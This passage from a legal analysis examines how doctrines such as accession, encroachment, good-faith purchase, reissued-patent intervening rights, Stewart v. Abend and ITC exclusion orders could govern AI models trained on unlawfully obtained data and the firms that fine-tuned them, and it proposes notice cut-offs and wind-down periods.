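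Older authorities asked whether the material had become a different kind of thing, as when grapes become wine, or whether the owner could still recognise it. Cooley thought recognition was a poor test, because an owner might trace a piece of wood into a church organ, but nobody would award him the organ. He preferred to compare the value each side had contributed. The maker keeps the organ because the value of the labour has "swallowed up" the value of the wood.

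Deliberate wrongdoers can fare much worse. In an earlier New York case, *Silsbury v. McCoon*, a wilful trespasser made whisky from someone else's corn, and the corn's owner got the whisky. Cooley described a similar rule for mixtures, which would be the closest comparison to merged models. Under that rule, a person who deliberately mixes his corn with a neighbour's so that nobody can tell them apart loses all of it, but one who does so by honest mistake keeps his share as far as circumstances allow.

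Accession can also be hard on honest people. In *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin* (1877), another of Cooley's opinions, landowners mistook their boundary and cut cordwood on a mining company's land, and the company took the wood. According to Lexplug's summary of the case, they could recover nothing for their labour because turning trees into cordwood had not transformed them enough. Equally honest improvers can therefore get everything or nothing, depending on how much value they added.

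Someone who unknowingly buys from a deliberate wrongdoer is in a worse position than someone who makes an honest mistake himself. In *Wooden-Ware Co. v. United States* (1882), a company bought timber without knowing that people had deliberately trespassed to cut it. The Supreme Court made the company pay the timber's value at the time of purchase, including the value the trespassers' labour had added.

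### Buildings that cross a boundary

When a building intrudes on a neighbour's land, a court can refuse to order demolition and make the builder pay damages instead, without deciding who owns the building. In *Golden Press, Inc. v. Rylands* (1951), Justice Stone explained for the Colorado Supreme Court when a judge should do this.

Golden Press built a one-storey business building about 160 feet long. The wall stood on the company's land, but the footings, seven to nine feet underground, projected between two and three and a half inches under the neighbours' property. A strip of land that wide would have been worth about $55. The company wanted to chip off the projecting concrete from the neighbours' side. The neighbours refused to let the company in and demanded that it work from its own side, tearing down the wall if necessary. The trial judge ordered the footings removed.

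Stone reversed that order and left the neighbours to seek damages. He held that a court may refuse to order removal if

- the encroachment is unintentional and slight;
- it doesn't affect the owner's use of the land;
- the damage is small and money can fairly compensate for it;
- removal would cause grave hardship or be unconscionable for some other reason.

A court may compare the hardship to each side when deciding whether a building must be removed, and Stone warned that it "should not become a party to extortion". Convenience alone doesn't justify leaving the building in place. A builder who encroaches deliberately may have to restore the land whatever the cost.

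The case is also relevant to notice, because the neighbours had complained throughout construction. Before the company poured the concrete, the brother of one of them warned the site superintendent that the building was about eight inches over the line. The superintendent disagreed but had the forms for the concrete moved, and the company had its own surveyor check the line again. Stone found no evidence against the company's good faith. He also noted that the neighbours took no legal action over the boundary until the wall was finished.

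An accusation, then, doesn't necessarily end a builder's good faith if the builder investigates and responds. Other courts still cite *Golden Press, Inc. v. Rylands*, including Montana's Supreme Court in 2017, according to vLex's list of later cases.

### Buying from a thief or a fraudster

A thief can't pass on ownership of stolen goods, even to a buyer who pays full price and suspects nothing. LibreTexts' *Title from Nonowners* explains that people can't transfer a better title than they have, and a thief has none. The original owner can take the goods back, and the buyer is left with a claim against the thief.

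A fraudster sometimes gets what lawyers call "voidable" title, because the owner chose to hand over the goods, even though he was deceived. The owner can cancel the deal, but if the fraudster first sells the goods to someone who pays for them in good faith, that person becomes the owner. Section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules that US states have adopted, applies this rule to several kinds of deception. Maine's version covers goods obtained by a buyer who lied about his identity, paid with a cheque that bounced, or committed criminal fraud.

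If someone takes a violin from a concert hall and sells it, the musician can recover it from the buyer. If the same person buys the violin from the musician with a bad cheque and then resells it, the second buyer can keep it. The usual justification is that the musician could have verified the cheque, while the second buyer had no way to know it was bad. Lexplug's summary of *West v. Roberts*, which was decided for a good-faith purchaser, gives this reason and notes a dissent that would have left the choice between the two innocent parties to the legislature.

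A buyer who qualifies pays the original owner nothing. To qualify, the buyer must not have known about the problem, or had reason to know about it, at the time of the sale. Learning about it later doesn't matter. Open Casebook's *Good-Faith Purchasers* places this doctrine next to accession and notes that both protect only people who acted in good faith.

The line between theft and fraud gives odd results when applied to training data. Everalbum's users handed over their photographs, but the company misled them about how it would use the pictures, which resembles fraud. Suno used recordings without asking the rights holders, which is closer to theft. By analogy, the law would protect a firm that built on Everalbum's models but not one that built on Suno's, even if both had been equally careful. The justification is weak here too, because ordinary users of a photo app were hardly better able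 than a business to discover what the company was doing.

### Using a stolen secret without knowing it

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act*, last amended in 1985, as a model for the states to enact. The Act directly addresses companies that use a trade secret without knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. If such a company makes a "material and prejudicial change of position" during that time, and a ban would be unfair, a court can treat the circumstances as exceptional and let the company keep using the secret for a reasonable royalty.

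Suppose a paint company buys a formula from a consultant and spends $2 million on a plant to produce it. A rival then proves that the consultant stole the formula. A court could let the plant operate and order the company to pay a royalty, but only for as long as the court could have banned use of the formula, say three years.

A similar exception applies to damages. In New Hampshire's version, as reproduced in the SLIHCQ Database, the victim of a misappropriation can't recover money to the extent that the defendant's earlier change of position would make recovery unfair. The paint company might therefore owe little or nothing for its past use.

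Only spending before notice counts in the company's favor. The $2 million plant is a reason to spare the company if the company finished it before having any reason to suspect a theft, but an extension started the month after the rival's letter is not.

This law could apply directly to AI. If someone stole a developer's secret weights and published them, a firm that innocently fine-tuned a copy would already have changed its position before learning of the theft. Publication would also weaken the developer's case for a ban, because weights that thousands of people have downloaded are hardly secret. Under the Act, a defendant can ask a court to end an injunction once the secret no longer exists, though the court may extend it for a reasonable time to remove the commercial advantage gained from the misappropriation.

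### When the owner's rights change later

Sometimes a builder infringes nothing when it starts, but the law later gives someone new rights over what it used. Congress has written two detailed rules for this, one for copyright and one for patents.

#### Restored copyrights

Many foreign works lost their US copyright, or never had it, for technical reasons such as a missed renewal. In 1994 Congress restored protection for those still in copyright in their home countries. The change took effect for most countries in 1996. People who had been lawfully printing, performing or adapting the works now needed permission. Section 104A of title 17 of the U.S. Code, *Copyright in restored works*, calls these people "reliance parties". The term covers people who were using a work before its country became eligible for restoration and kept doing so, people who had made or acquired copies by then, and some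 of their successors.

The copyright owner can't enforce the restored right against a reliance party without giving notice. The owner may file a notice with the Copyright Office within 24 months of restoration, or send one directly to the reliance party at any time. The reliance party then has twelve months to continue what it was doing, such as selling off its stock, without liability. This protection doesn't cover copies it makes after the notice.

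Derivative works, such as films, translations or musical arrangements based on an earlier work, get better treatment. A derivative model might or might not count as one. If a reliance party made a derivative work before the cut-off, which for most countries was December 8, 1994, it may keep exploiting that work for the rest of the copyright's term if it pays the owner reasonable compensation. If the two can't agree on an amount, a federal court sets it, taking into account the harm to the market for the original and how much creative expression each side contributed.

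So if an American publisher had translated a Russian novel in 1985, when the novel had no US copyright, the rule let the publisher keep selling that translation but didn't cover a new one.

The rules on notice are also unusually precise. An owner's notice to a reliance party must identify the restored work and the work that uses it, state which uses the owner objects to, and give an address and telephone number. A deliberate false statement on a material point voids the owner's claims. Neither the social media post about Kimi K3 nor the September advisory from the intelligence agencies would meet this standard.

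#### Reissued patents

A patent defines an invention in numbered statements called claims. An owner who discovers that an error made the claims too narrow or too broad can surrender the patent and obtain a corrected one. Sections 251 and 252 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, *Reissue of defective patents*, govern this process. To broaden the claims, the owner must apply within two years of the original grant.

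Suppose the original patent claims a bicycle brake with two springs, and a competitor starts making one with a single spring. The patent office then reissues the patent with a claim that covers any number of springs. The competitor had read the patent correctly and stayed outside its original claims, so the law gives the competitor "intervening rights". USPTO's *Effect of Reissue*, part of the patent office's manual, divides these rights into two defences.

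The "absolute" defence covers specific items that the competitor made, bought or used before the reissue. The competitor can go on using or selling those brakes and owes nothing for them. The "equitable" defence covers production that the competitor had started or substantially prepared for. The court can let that production continue on terms it considers fair, which could include a royalty, to protect "investments made or business commenced".

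The text of section 252 doesn't require good faith, and the date of the reissue matters, not the date when the competitor heard of it. But the competitor can't use the absolute defence if the brakes also infringe a valid claim that was already in the original patent, because it could have found that claim by reading the patent.

### A finished film and the story beneath it

Without a special rule like these, copyright law gives much less weight to what a builder has added. The classic example is *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court case about the film *Rear Window*.

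The film was based on "It Had to Be Murder", a story that Cornell Woolrich published in a detective magazine in 1942. US copyright then lasted 28 years and could be renewed for another 28. In 1945 Woolrich sold the film rights to six stories, including this one, for $9,250, and promised to renew the copyrights and transfer the film rights for the second term. The actor James Stewart and the director Alfred Hitchcock later bought the film rights to this story for $10,000 through their production company, and the film came out in 1954.

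Woolrich died in 1968, before he could renew, and under the law of the time his death ended his promise. His executor renewed the copyright and sold it to Sheldon Abend for $650 and 10% of the proceeds. Abend objected when a television network broadcast the film in 1971, and he settled a first lawsuit for $25,000. In 1977 a federal appeals court decided in another case, *Rohauer v. Killiam Shows*, that the owner of a derivative work could keep using it in these circumstances. The film's owners apparently relied on that decision when they re-released *Rear Window* in cinemas and on video. The re-release brought in $12 million, and Abend sued again.

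The Supreme Court ruled for Abend and rejected *Rohauer*. The owners of the film had rights in what they had added but still needed permission to use the story. The Court held that it was irrelevant whether the story was "inseparably intertwined" with the film. It gave the example of a condensed book, whose author may add very little. Under *Rohauer*, that author could have kept publishing the condensed version without any right to the original. The Court said Congress could change the law if the result made it too hard to keep creative works in circulation.

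But the Court didn't decide what remedy Abend should get. The Ninth Circuit had discussed that in the decision under review, *Abend v. MCA, Inc.* (1988). It thought an injunction would cause "great injustice", because much of the film's success came from its director and stars. The owners couldn't separate their own work from Woolrich's, so an injunction would have made their rights in the film worthless. The public would also have lost a classic film. The Ninth Circuit therefore told the trial court to award damages and a share of the profits if the film's owners had no other defence.

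Courts didn't have to divide the profits exactly. The Ninth Circuit pointed to a 1939 case in which Judge Learned Hand gave the owners of a play 20% of the profits from a film that copied it. Hand admitted there was no real standard for the figure, but thought giving the owners everything would certainly be unjust. Hitchcock had testified that *Rear Window* was at least "20 percent Cornell Woolrich". If the whole $12 million had been profit, 20% would have been $2.4 million.

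The film's owners knew about Abend's claim years before the re-release, so they were not innocent in the way Wetherbee was. The Ninth Circuit still refused to support a ban. Pamela Samuelson found in the *William & Mary Law Review* that copyright courts used to presume irreparable harm once a plaintiff proved infringement, but denied injunctions more often after an influential 2010 appeals court ruling applied all four parts of the *eBay* test to copyright.

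### Applying the rules to a fine-tuned model

Suppose a firm downloads a free open-weight model and spends $300,000 fine-tuning it to process insurance claims. A court later finds that the developer knowingly trained the model on unlawfully copied books. The developer spent $50 million on training, and a licence for the books would have cost $100,000. These figures are invented. The last column of the table shows the likely result for this firm under each rule, if a court borrowed it.

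| Rule | What triggers it | What the builder keeps | What it pays | Effect of notice | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accession | Honest work that adds great value to another's materials | The finished product | Damages for the materials | Protects only work done before it | Uncertain, because it depends on what counts as the materials |
| Encroachment | A slight, honest intrusion that is very costly to remove | The building | Damages | A complaint isn't decisive if the builder responds to it | Keeps the model if the books do little harm there and switching would be a grave hardship |
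| Good-faith purchase | Buying goods from someone who obtained them by fraud | The goods | Only the purchase price | Irrelevant after the purchase | Probably loses, since it paid nothing for the model |
| Trade secrets | A serious commitment before learning of the misappropriation | Continued use, in exceptional cases | A reasonable royalty | Later commitments don't count | Could continue for a royalty |
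| Reliance parties | Use of a foreign work before its US copyright returned | Existing derivative works, and other existing uses for twelve months | Reasonable compensation for derivative works | Starts the twelve months | Keeps this version and pays, but can't make a new one |
| Intervening rights | Products or preparations that predate a reissued patent | Existing items, and sometimes further production | Nothing for existing items, and the court's terms for the rest | The date of reissue counts instead | Probably loses, since the training was unlawful from the start |
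| *Stewart v. Abend* | Use of an underlying work after permission has lapsed | Rights in its own additions | Damages and a share of the profits | Didn't rule out a money remedy | Liable if the weights contain the books, but might avoid a ban |

Accession could give three different answers. If the base model is the material, the firm's $300,000 is about 0.6% of the combined cost, so the firm has added little to someone else's property. If the books are the material, the training and fine-tuning together cost about 500 times as much as the licence, a far higher ratio than the 27 to one between Wetherbee's labour and the timber. But *Wooden-Ware* suggests that an honest buyer gets no credit for what a deliberate wrongdoer added. The firm would then have only its own $300,000 to set against $100,000 of books, a ratio of three to one, which is well below Wetherbee's. Cost is an imperfect substitute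 for the value that Cooley wanted to compare, especially for a model that anyone can download free.

Encroachment fits this case better because it doesn't require a court to award the whole model to one side. The judge would ask how much the unlawful material would harm its owner if it stayed, and what removing it would cost the builder. If the builder could move to another base model for $50,000, it would have trouble proving grave hardship. If the model reproduced whole chapters, the intrusion would not be slight, and it would affect the authors' use of their books.

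The firm's most obvious difficulty in relying on good-faith purchase is that it didn't pay. It might argue that accepting the licence terms was a kind of payment. Even then, owning goods is different from having permission to copy them. Someone who buys a pirated novel in good faith may own the paper but can't print more copies, and every installation of a model is a copy.

The two rules made by Congress are the most generous to existing investments, but they protect people whose investments were lawful when they made them. The insurance firm resembles a competitor that infringed a claim already in the original patent, although that competitor could have read the claim and the firm couldn't have seen the training data. A builder would more closely resemble the people those rules protect if the law itself changed, for example if a legislature withdrew an exception that had allowed training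 on published books. A builder who had relied only on a lower court's view that such training was lawful would be closer to the owners of *Rear Window*, whose reliance on *Rohauer* didn't save them from liability.

Under several of these rules, a builder that receives notice keeps the protection it already has but gains no more. Under the British rule on infringing articles in the Getty case, by contrast, ignorance would have protected a business only until it learned of the problem. A court that borrowed the older American approach would protect only what the builder had on the day of notice, so the builder could keep that version of its model, subject to payment.

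### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone can easily copy a model file. This helps the builder in one respect, because letting it keep a copy doesn't deprive the owner of anything physical, whereas the landowners couldn't have the hoops if Wetherbee kept them. But a builder allowed to keep a model could soon be running it on a hundred servers, while Golden Press's footings could never spread beyond three and a half inches.

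The two statutes show how hard it is to limit protection for good-faith builders. Section 252 gives its strongest protection to the "specific thing" that existed before the reissue, and section 104A denies its twelve-month grace period to new copies. If either limit were applied literally to software, the protection could be nearly useless to an honest firm, because its cloud provider may make a new copy of the weights whenever it moves them to another machine. A looser limit might let the firm supply copies to anyone, including the developer that lost the lawsuit. Both statutes also protect some successors of the original builder. If a similar rule covered models, a banned developer might try to regain its model by buying a firm that was still allowed to use it.

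The builder's contribution is also hard to separate from the original. Anyone with the base model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones, but the builder's changes alone would be of as little use as Hitchcock's camera work without the plot. Dividing the value is harder than it was for the hoops, whose material had a market price before and after the work. The Ninth Circuit accepted a rough division for *Rear Window*, which had one underlying story and one known owner. The insurance firm's model might depend on millions of texts, and administering a fair payment to each author could cost more than the payments themselves.

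Most of the rules also assume that money can repair the harm. They replace the owner's right to stop the builder with a right to payment, which makes sense for $25 of timber or a share of a film's profits. Payment is less suitable for people whose faces a company used to train a recognition system, if the system can still identify them in the street. It is unsuitable for a model that helps its users build weapons, because the likely victims have no property rights in the model and may never be in court to collect.

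The encroachment rule can deal with hazardous models because it spares the builder only if the damage is small and compensable, but accession has no such condition. Cooley compared the value of the timber with the value of the labour and did not need to consider whether the hoops were dangerous. A court that applied only his test could let a firm keep a hazardous model because the firm had made it much more valuable.

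## How import bans treat products that contain an infringing part

The disputes over hoops, walls and films each involved one owner and one builder. US import law has dealt with a situation closer to that of a banned model, in which many companies have already built a patent-infringing part into their own products. The International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency, can block imports of infringing goods. It has long had to decide whether a ban on a foreign-made chip should also block phones and computers that contain the chip but were made by firms that nobody sued.

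Congress set the rules in section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 (*Unfair practices in import trade*, 19 U.S.C. 1337). A company complains that imports infringe its US patent, copyright or trademark, and the International Trade Commission (ITC) investigates the firms named in the complaint, called respondents. If the ITC finds a violation, it must exclude the goods unless it decides against exclusion because of the effects on public health and welfare, competition, US production or consumers. Exclusion is therefore the default, whereas a plaintiff in court must justify an injunction under *eBay*. Customs officers enforce the order at the ports, and the president has 60 days to disapprove it for policy reasons.

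### Limited and general exclusion orders

A limited exclusion order, the default, covers only the goods of respondents that broke the law. A general exclusion order covers infringing goods whoever imports them, even if the importer had no part in the case. Section 1337(d)(2) allows a general order only if

- importers would otherwise get around a limited order; or
- violations follow a pattern and the infringing goods are hard to trace to their source.

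Suppose a company proves that one factory's phone chargers infringe its patent. A limited order blocks imports of that factory's chargers. If the factory keeps reappearing under new names, or hundreds of anonymous online sellers offer the same charger, the company can ask for a general order. Its complaint must still name every respondent that reasonable diligence would find, according to the law firm Fish & Richardson's *ITC General Exclusion Orders* (2025).

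The ITC has considered a product's size, portability, ease of production and expense when judging the risk of circumvention, according to Morrison Foerster's *ITC General Exclusion Orders Targeting All Importers Are on the Rise*. JD Supra's *General Exclusion Orders Enjoin Everyone* notes that outsiders bound by a general exclusion order can appeal to the Federal Circuit, which reviews the ITC's decisions.

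### The EPROMs factors

Trade lawyers call a product that contains an infringing part a downstream product. The ITC set out how to treat such products in a case about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. Intel had complained about chips made by or for several companies, including Hyundai, and wanted the ITC to exclude Hyundai's computers, telecommunications equipment, car electronics and cars, since any of them might contain the chips.

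In *Certain Erasable Programmable Read-Only Memories* (1989), the ITC weighed Intel's interest in complete protection against the disruption to legitimate trade. It listed nine factors, which have close equivalents for AI models.

| EPROMs factor | Equivalent question for a derivative model |
|---|---|
| Value of the infringing part compared with the whole product | How much of the product's value comes from the banned model? |
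| Who makes the downstream product | Does the defendant control it, or an unconnected builder? |
| Extra benefit to the complainant of excluding it | How much would the plaintiff gain beyond a ban on the original? |
| Extra harm to the respondents | How much more would the defendant lose? |
| Burden on third parties | What would good-faith builders and their customers lose? |
| Availability of alternatives without the part | Can builders switch to another base model? |
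| Likelihood that the product contains the part | How good is the evidence of descent? |
| Opportunity to evade a narrower order | Could the defendant bring the model back by fine-tuning or distilling it? |
| Whether customs officers can enforce the order | Can anyone find and check the copies? |

The ITC excluded infringing chips mounted on circuit boards, because an importer could easily remove them and sell them separately. It also excluded Hyundai's computers, telecommunications equipment and car electronics that contained the chips, but not Hyundai's cars, because it thought banning those would be excessive and add little to Intel's protection. Intel had not asked for a ban on other manufacturers' products, and the ITC thought the paperwork would burden those manufacturers more than the ban would help Intel.

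Even if a chip accounted for very little of a computer's price, the ITC gave it weight because the computer couldn't run without it. By that reasoning, the first factor would count heavily against a fine-tuned model, which can't run without its base model, however much the builder had added.

The evidence against Hyundai's products was weak. Intel described buying one Hyundai computer, but the EPROMs in it came from Fujitsu, which had no part in the case. Hyundai still had to certify that its products contained no infringing chips. Three of the six commissioners declined to join the discussion of the factors, which are listed without weights.

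### The exemption for phones already on sale

Broadcom complained to the ITC in 2005 that Qualcomm's chips for third-generation mobile phones infringed its patents, including one on saving battery power. Broadcom named only Qualcomm, but other companies bought the chips abroad, built them into phones and shipped the phones to the United States.

After finding that Qualcomm had infringed the battery patent, the ITC faced a difficult choice of remedy. Banning only the chips would give Broadcom little or no relief, because few chips entered the country outside a phone. Banning every phone that contained them would greatly burden third parties, because there were few alternatives. Courts would face the same choice with a model that reaches most of its users inside other companies' products.

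On June 7, 2007, after a two-day public hearing, the commissioners voted 4–2 for a compromise (ITC, 2007). The order excluded new phone models that contained the chips but exempted any model that companies were already importing for sale to the public. Manufacturers could keep shipping units of the exempt models.

The two dissenters would have excluded the chips but not other companies' phones. This would have put the direct burden on Qualcomm and been easier to administer. One dissenter, Chairman Daniel Pearson, thought the majority's order would harm the public even with the exemption. The other, Dean Pinkert, thought the ITC had too little evidence to judge the exemption.

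Qualcomm's chief executive, Paul Jacobs, said the ban would stop "tens of millions" of phones, according to Fox News' *Agency Bans Qualcomm Chips in New U.S. Cell Phones*. An analyst at the research company iSuppli, quoted by the trade magazine TWICE, expected it to affect 11 models and 4.2 million phones in 2007. The two figures may cover different periods, and Jacobs was arguing against the ban. Qualcomm's shares rose by as much as 2.4% after the announcement. Investors seem to have valued the exemption for existing phones, which some had feared would also be banned.

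The US Trade Representative, Susan Schwab, declined to lift the ban, InternetNews reported in *Qualcomm Product Ban Looms*. According to TWICE, Qualcomm and the phone networks had by then found ways to bring some of the banned phones to market.

### *Kyocera v. ITC*

Phone makers and network operators that Broadcom had not named in its complaint appealed. They persuaded the Federal Circuit to suspend the exclusion order during the appeal, according to Jones Day (2009), the law firm that represented ten of them.

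In *Kyocera Wireless Corp v ITC* (2008), the Federal Circuit threw out the order because the statute confines a limited order to "persons determined by the Commission to be violating" it. The ITC had read the statute to cover any product containing a violator's chip, no matter who made or imported the product. The ITC and Broadcom warned that the court's reading would let unnamed importers escape. The court replied that Congress had provided general orders for that purpose, and that anyone seeking one had to meet the stricter test.

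The court had little sympathy for Broadcom, which could have named the phone makers or sought a general order but did neither. Broadcom knew who the phone makers were and that nearly all the chips entered the country in their phones. The court also distinguished the EPROMs case, where the order covered Hyundai's own downstream products. In January 2009 the ITC withdrew its orders against Qualcomm in a notice titled *Remand of Investigation to Presiding Administrative Law Judge; Rescission of Remedial Orders*.

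The court in *Kyocera* objected to the exclusion of outsiders' new phones under a limited order, not to the exemption for existing phones. In 2022 the ITC again accommodated existing users when it delayed a ban by up to a year for firms that were using the infringing products in a chip-manufacturing project (*Commission Opinion*, 2022). It is less clear whether the EPROMs factors still apply. JD Supra's *Downstream Remedy at the ITC* noted that the ITC had not definitively settled the question after *Kyocera*.

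#### Nvidia's boards

A limited order can still cover the product of a company that is not a respondent if a respondent manufactures it. In February 2025 the ITC issued a limited order after a complaint by Vicor, which owns patents on power converters for AI servers. The respondents included two converter makers, Delta and Cyntec, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta. Nvidia was not a respondent, but Quanta made Nvidia's Blackwell boards, which carry AI processors.

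Nvidia and Quanta argued that the order didn't cover the boards because they contained no Delta or Cyntec converters, the only ones the ITC had examined. Nvidia also argued that the boards contained no converter modules at all. Customs officials asked the ITC, which replied that the order covered any infringing product of a respondent within the scope of the investigation, even if the parts came from an outside supplier. On July 8, 2025, U.S. Customs and Border Protection held in *Ruling Request* (2025) that the boards were subject to exclusion unless a further inquiry found them outside that scope. The importer had to prove that the boards could enter, even though nobody had yet found that they infringed.

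The ITC has since opened another investigation on Vicor's complaint, which again covers whole computing systems, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *IPR News* (2026).

Nvidia is in a similar position to a builder whose fine-tuned model runs on a banned developer's servers, because each depends on a company that is a party to the case without being a party itself. Customs law also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the product in use, as Mukherjee and Chang would for tainted models.

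### Applying the scheme to models

A court that borrowed this scheme would start with a narrow order against the defendant and its own derivative models. It would extend the order to other people's models only if the plaintiff proved either evasion or a pattern of violations from sources that were hard to trace. The broader order would exempt products that builders already had on the market.

Suppose a court bans a developer's model in June. An unrelated software firm has been selling a fine-tuned version to hospitals since March, and the order does not affect it. In September the plaintiff proves that the developer has passed the weights to three shell companies, which sell the model under new names. The court broadens the order so that the shell companies lose their models and the software firm can't build another product on the banned weights, though it can keep its March version.

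An ordinary US court probably couldn't issue the September order without new legislation, because an injunction normally doesn't bind non-parties who act independently. The ITC can bind outsiders because Congress gave it that power over imports. A court could more easily copy the ITC's procedure. The ITC let six outside companies join the 2006 remedy hearing in the Qualcomm case, and it heard from dozens of witnesses the following year. A judge could likewise hear from builders before deciding how far an order should extend.

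Courts would need a stricter test for evasion. If a judge asked only whether a product is portable and cheap to reproduce, nearly every open-weight model would qualify for a broad order. Even Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, would take up about 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A court that wanted to keep narrow orders as the default would need evidence that someone had evaded one or was preparing to.

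The ITC set the exemption's cut-off at the date of its order, two years after Broadcom complained, so manufacturers could get an exemption by launching phones while the case was pending. For AI models, an earlier cut-off, such as the day builders received notice of the lawsuit, would make this harder. The exemption should also exclude the defendant's own derivatives, much as the 2007 exemption excluded chips that Qualcomm shipped separately.

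Deciding which products already existed would be harder for AI models. A phone model changes little after its launch, and customers eventually want a newer one, so the 2007 exemption would have mattered less over time. A builder may retrain its AI model every month. If each new version lost the exemption, the builder couldn't correct a dangerous error without losing it, but an exemption that covered every new version might never end.

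Import law also offers little guidance on distilled models. Even a general exclusion order covers only infringing goods. The phone makers' products infringed the patent when they ran Qualcomm's battery-saving software, but a student model might contain nothing from the copied works that made its teacher unlawful. Section 337 covers goods made abroad by a patented process, but it has no matching provision for goods made using copyright infringement. A complaint about distillation itself would probably have to rely on the section's general ban on "unfair methods of competition", which applies only when there is actual or threatened harm to US industry or commerce.

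### Downloads are not "articles"

The ITC itself probably couldn't use this scheme against a downloaded model. Section 337 applies to the importation of "articles", and the Federal Circuit has held that data sent over the internet is not an article.

*ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015) concerned clear plastic teeth aligners. ClearCorrect scanned a patient's teeth in the United States and sent the scan to an affiliate in Pakistan. The affiliate designed a series of tooth positions and sent back digital models of them, which ClearCorrect 3D-printed and used to shape the aligners. A competitor, Align Technology, complained of patent infringement. The ITC decided that the incoming data were articles and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them.

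The Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one. It held that "articles" means "material things", relying partly on dictionaries from around 1922, when Congress first used the word in this law. The ITC had ordered the company directly rather than instructing customs officers, but that made no difference, because without an imported article there was no violation to remedy.

Weights that an American firm downloads from a server in Beijing would appear to fall outside section 337 for the same reason. The court noted that the case didn't involve data on a physical medium such as a disk or thumb drive. If a model's weights infringed a US copyright, the ITC might therefore be able to block the import of a server containing the weights but not a download of the same file. The dissenting judge, Pauline Newman, objected to this distinction and thought the ruling had locked the ITC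 into "technological antiquity", according to Mondaq's *The International Trade Commission Has No Authority To Prevent Infringing Digital Data*. In *Getty*, by contrast, the English High Court was willing to treat downloaded weights as imported articles.

The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear *ClearCorrect* in 2016 (Beise, 2016, in *USA*). In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so the ITC can no longer try to get around the ruling by arguing that "articles" is ambiguous and that courts must defer to its reading. Congress could change the result in *ClearCorrect* by adding digital transmissions to the statute.

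An amended statute would still depend on the model crossing a border. A model trained and sold in California never does, and a foreign developer can keep its weights at home and sell Americans only the model's answers. Customs officers can hold a container at a port until the importer proves that the goods are lawful, but no official can hold back a model that a builder has already downloaded.

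## Orders that spare good-faith builders and still block evasion

No official can stop a downloaded model at a border, so a court has to decide what the people who already hold copies may do with them. It could treat them differently, letting one builder keep its model for a fee, giving another six months to replace its model and ordering a third to shut its model down at once.

Mukherjee and Chang rank the remedies by severity. The mildest are injunctions that cover only the tainted part of a model or last for a fixed period. If a permanent ban would be disproportionate, a court can order a continuing royalty instead, and the copyright owner can claim damages and profits for past use. The most severe remedy is destruction, which is for wilful and continued infringement or for a taint that nobody can remove. The ranking doesn't determine which builder should get which remedy.

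Most of these terms can bind a builder only if the plaintiff also sues that builder, or if the builder's model runs on the defendant's servers. A plaintiff could extend the terms to other builders by promising not to sue anyone who follows them.

### A cut-off date tied to notice

The Federal Circuit's *i4i v. Microsoft* (2009) shows how a cut-off date can protect customers. A small company, i4i, had proved that Microsoft Word's feature for editing documents with custom tags infringed its patent. The injunction covered only copies of Word sold or licensed after it took effect. Earlier customers could keep using the feature and getting technical support. The court thought this greatly reduced the harm to the public, including companies that licensed Word and manufacturers that distributed it.

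Under that order, Microsoft could keep adding protected customers until the injunction took effect. A cut-off at the point of notice would prevent this, because it would protect only the versions that builders already had in use. To prove which version it had, a builder could lodge a hash of the weights with the court or a neutral registry. (A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight would change it.)

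European privacy regulators already have guidance on what a builder should check before that date. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) covers firms that deploy a model that still contains personal data its developer used unlawfully. Authorities should ask whether the firm made an "appropriate assessment" of how the developer had built the model, including where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a violation. The riskier the model is for the people whose data it contains, the more thorough the assessment may have to be. A developer's declaration that it complied with the law counts as evidence but isn't conclusive.

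This standard suits small builders fairly well, because a firm can look up court rulings even if it can't inspect the training data. The EDPB also notes that a developer that has had to erase data may have a duty to tell the firms using its model. That would give those firms clear notice, although the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who downloaded it.

If the cut-off is tied to notice, a rival could also file a weak complaint to discourage anyone from building on a model for the two or three years the case takes. A court could reduce this risk by requiring the notice to identify the model and the alleged wrong precisely, and by letting builders fix errors and security flaws in protected versions while the case continues.

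### Time to switch

Broadcom also sued Qualcomm in federal court, over different patents from those in the ITC case that led to the 2007 exemption for existing handsets. In May 2007 a California jury found that Qualcomm had infringed three patents. The judge banned the infringing products but allowed sales to continue until January 31, 2009, if Qualcomm paid a royalty. In *Broadcom Corp. v. Qualcomm* (2008), the Federal Circuit invalidated the relevant claim of one patent but upheld the ban for the other two, including the sunset period.

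The trial judge had found that an immediate ban would harm network carriers and phone makers that relied on Qualcomm's chips, although Broadcom had not sued them in this case. He allowed 20 months from the verdict. A phone took about 18 months to reach consumers after its maker had chosen a chip. Law Journal Newsletters' *IP News* (2013) describes a similar case, *Broadcom v. Emulex*, in which the appeals court upheld an 18-month sunset period. In that market, four large manufacturers chose components and kept them until their next design cycle.

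In both cases, the wind-down period was long enough for customers to replace the part. AI builders may need less time. Based on DoorDash's estimates, an order could allow six months for a deeply embedded model and thirty days for most others.

The judge needs evidence from both sides to set these periods. In *i4i*, the trial judge gave Microsoft 60 days to comply. The Federal Circuit extended this to five months because the only evidence on timing was a Microsoft employee's estimate that the work would take at least that long. A plaintiff in an AI case who leaves the estimate to the defendant could easily end up with a longer wind-down than builders need.

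Much of the burden of a wind-down period falls on the plaintiff, because the wrong continues while builders switch to another model. A launderer could also use the time to distil the banned model, which means training another model on its answers. The order should therefore forbid builders from adding customers, passing on the model's weights or distilling it during the wind-down. An honest builder can still train a replacement on its own examples.

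The Federal Circuit also pointed out that Qualcomm could have begun redesigning its products when Broadcom sued, more than two years before the verdict. A court might similarly expect a builder with notice to test a substitute before the judgment, but the money spent on switching completely would be wasted if the plaintiff lost.

### Paying to continue

Under *Paice v. Toyota* (2007), a US court that refuses an injunction in a patent case can set a royalty for future use if the parties can't agree on a licence. A later court opinion on FindLaw notes that courts have often set a higher rate for such use because the infringer now knows it is infringing.

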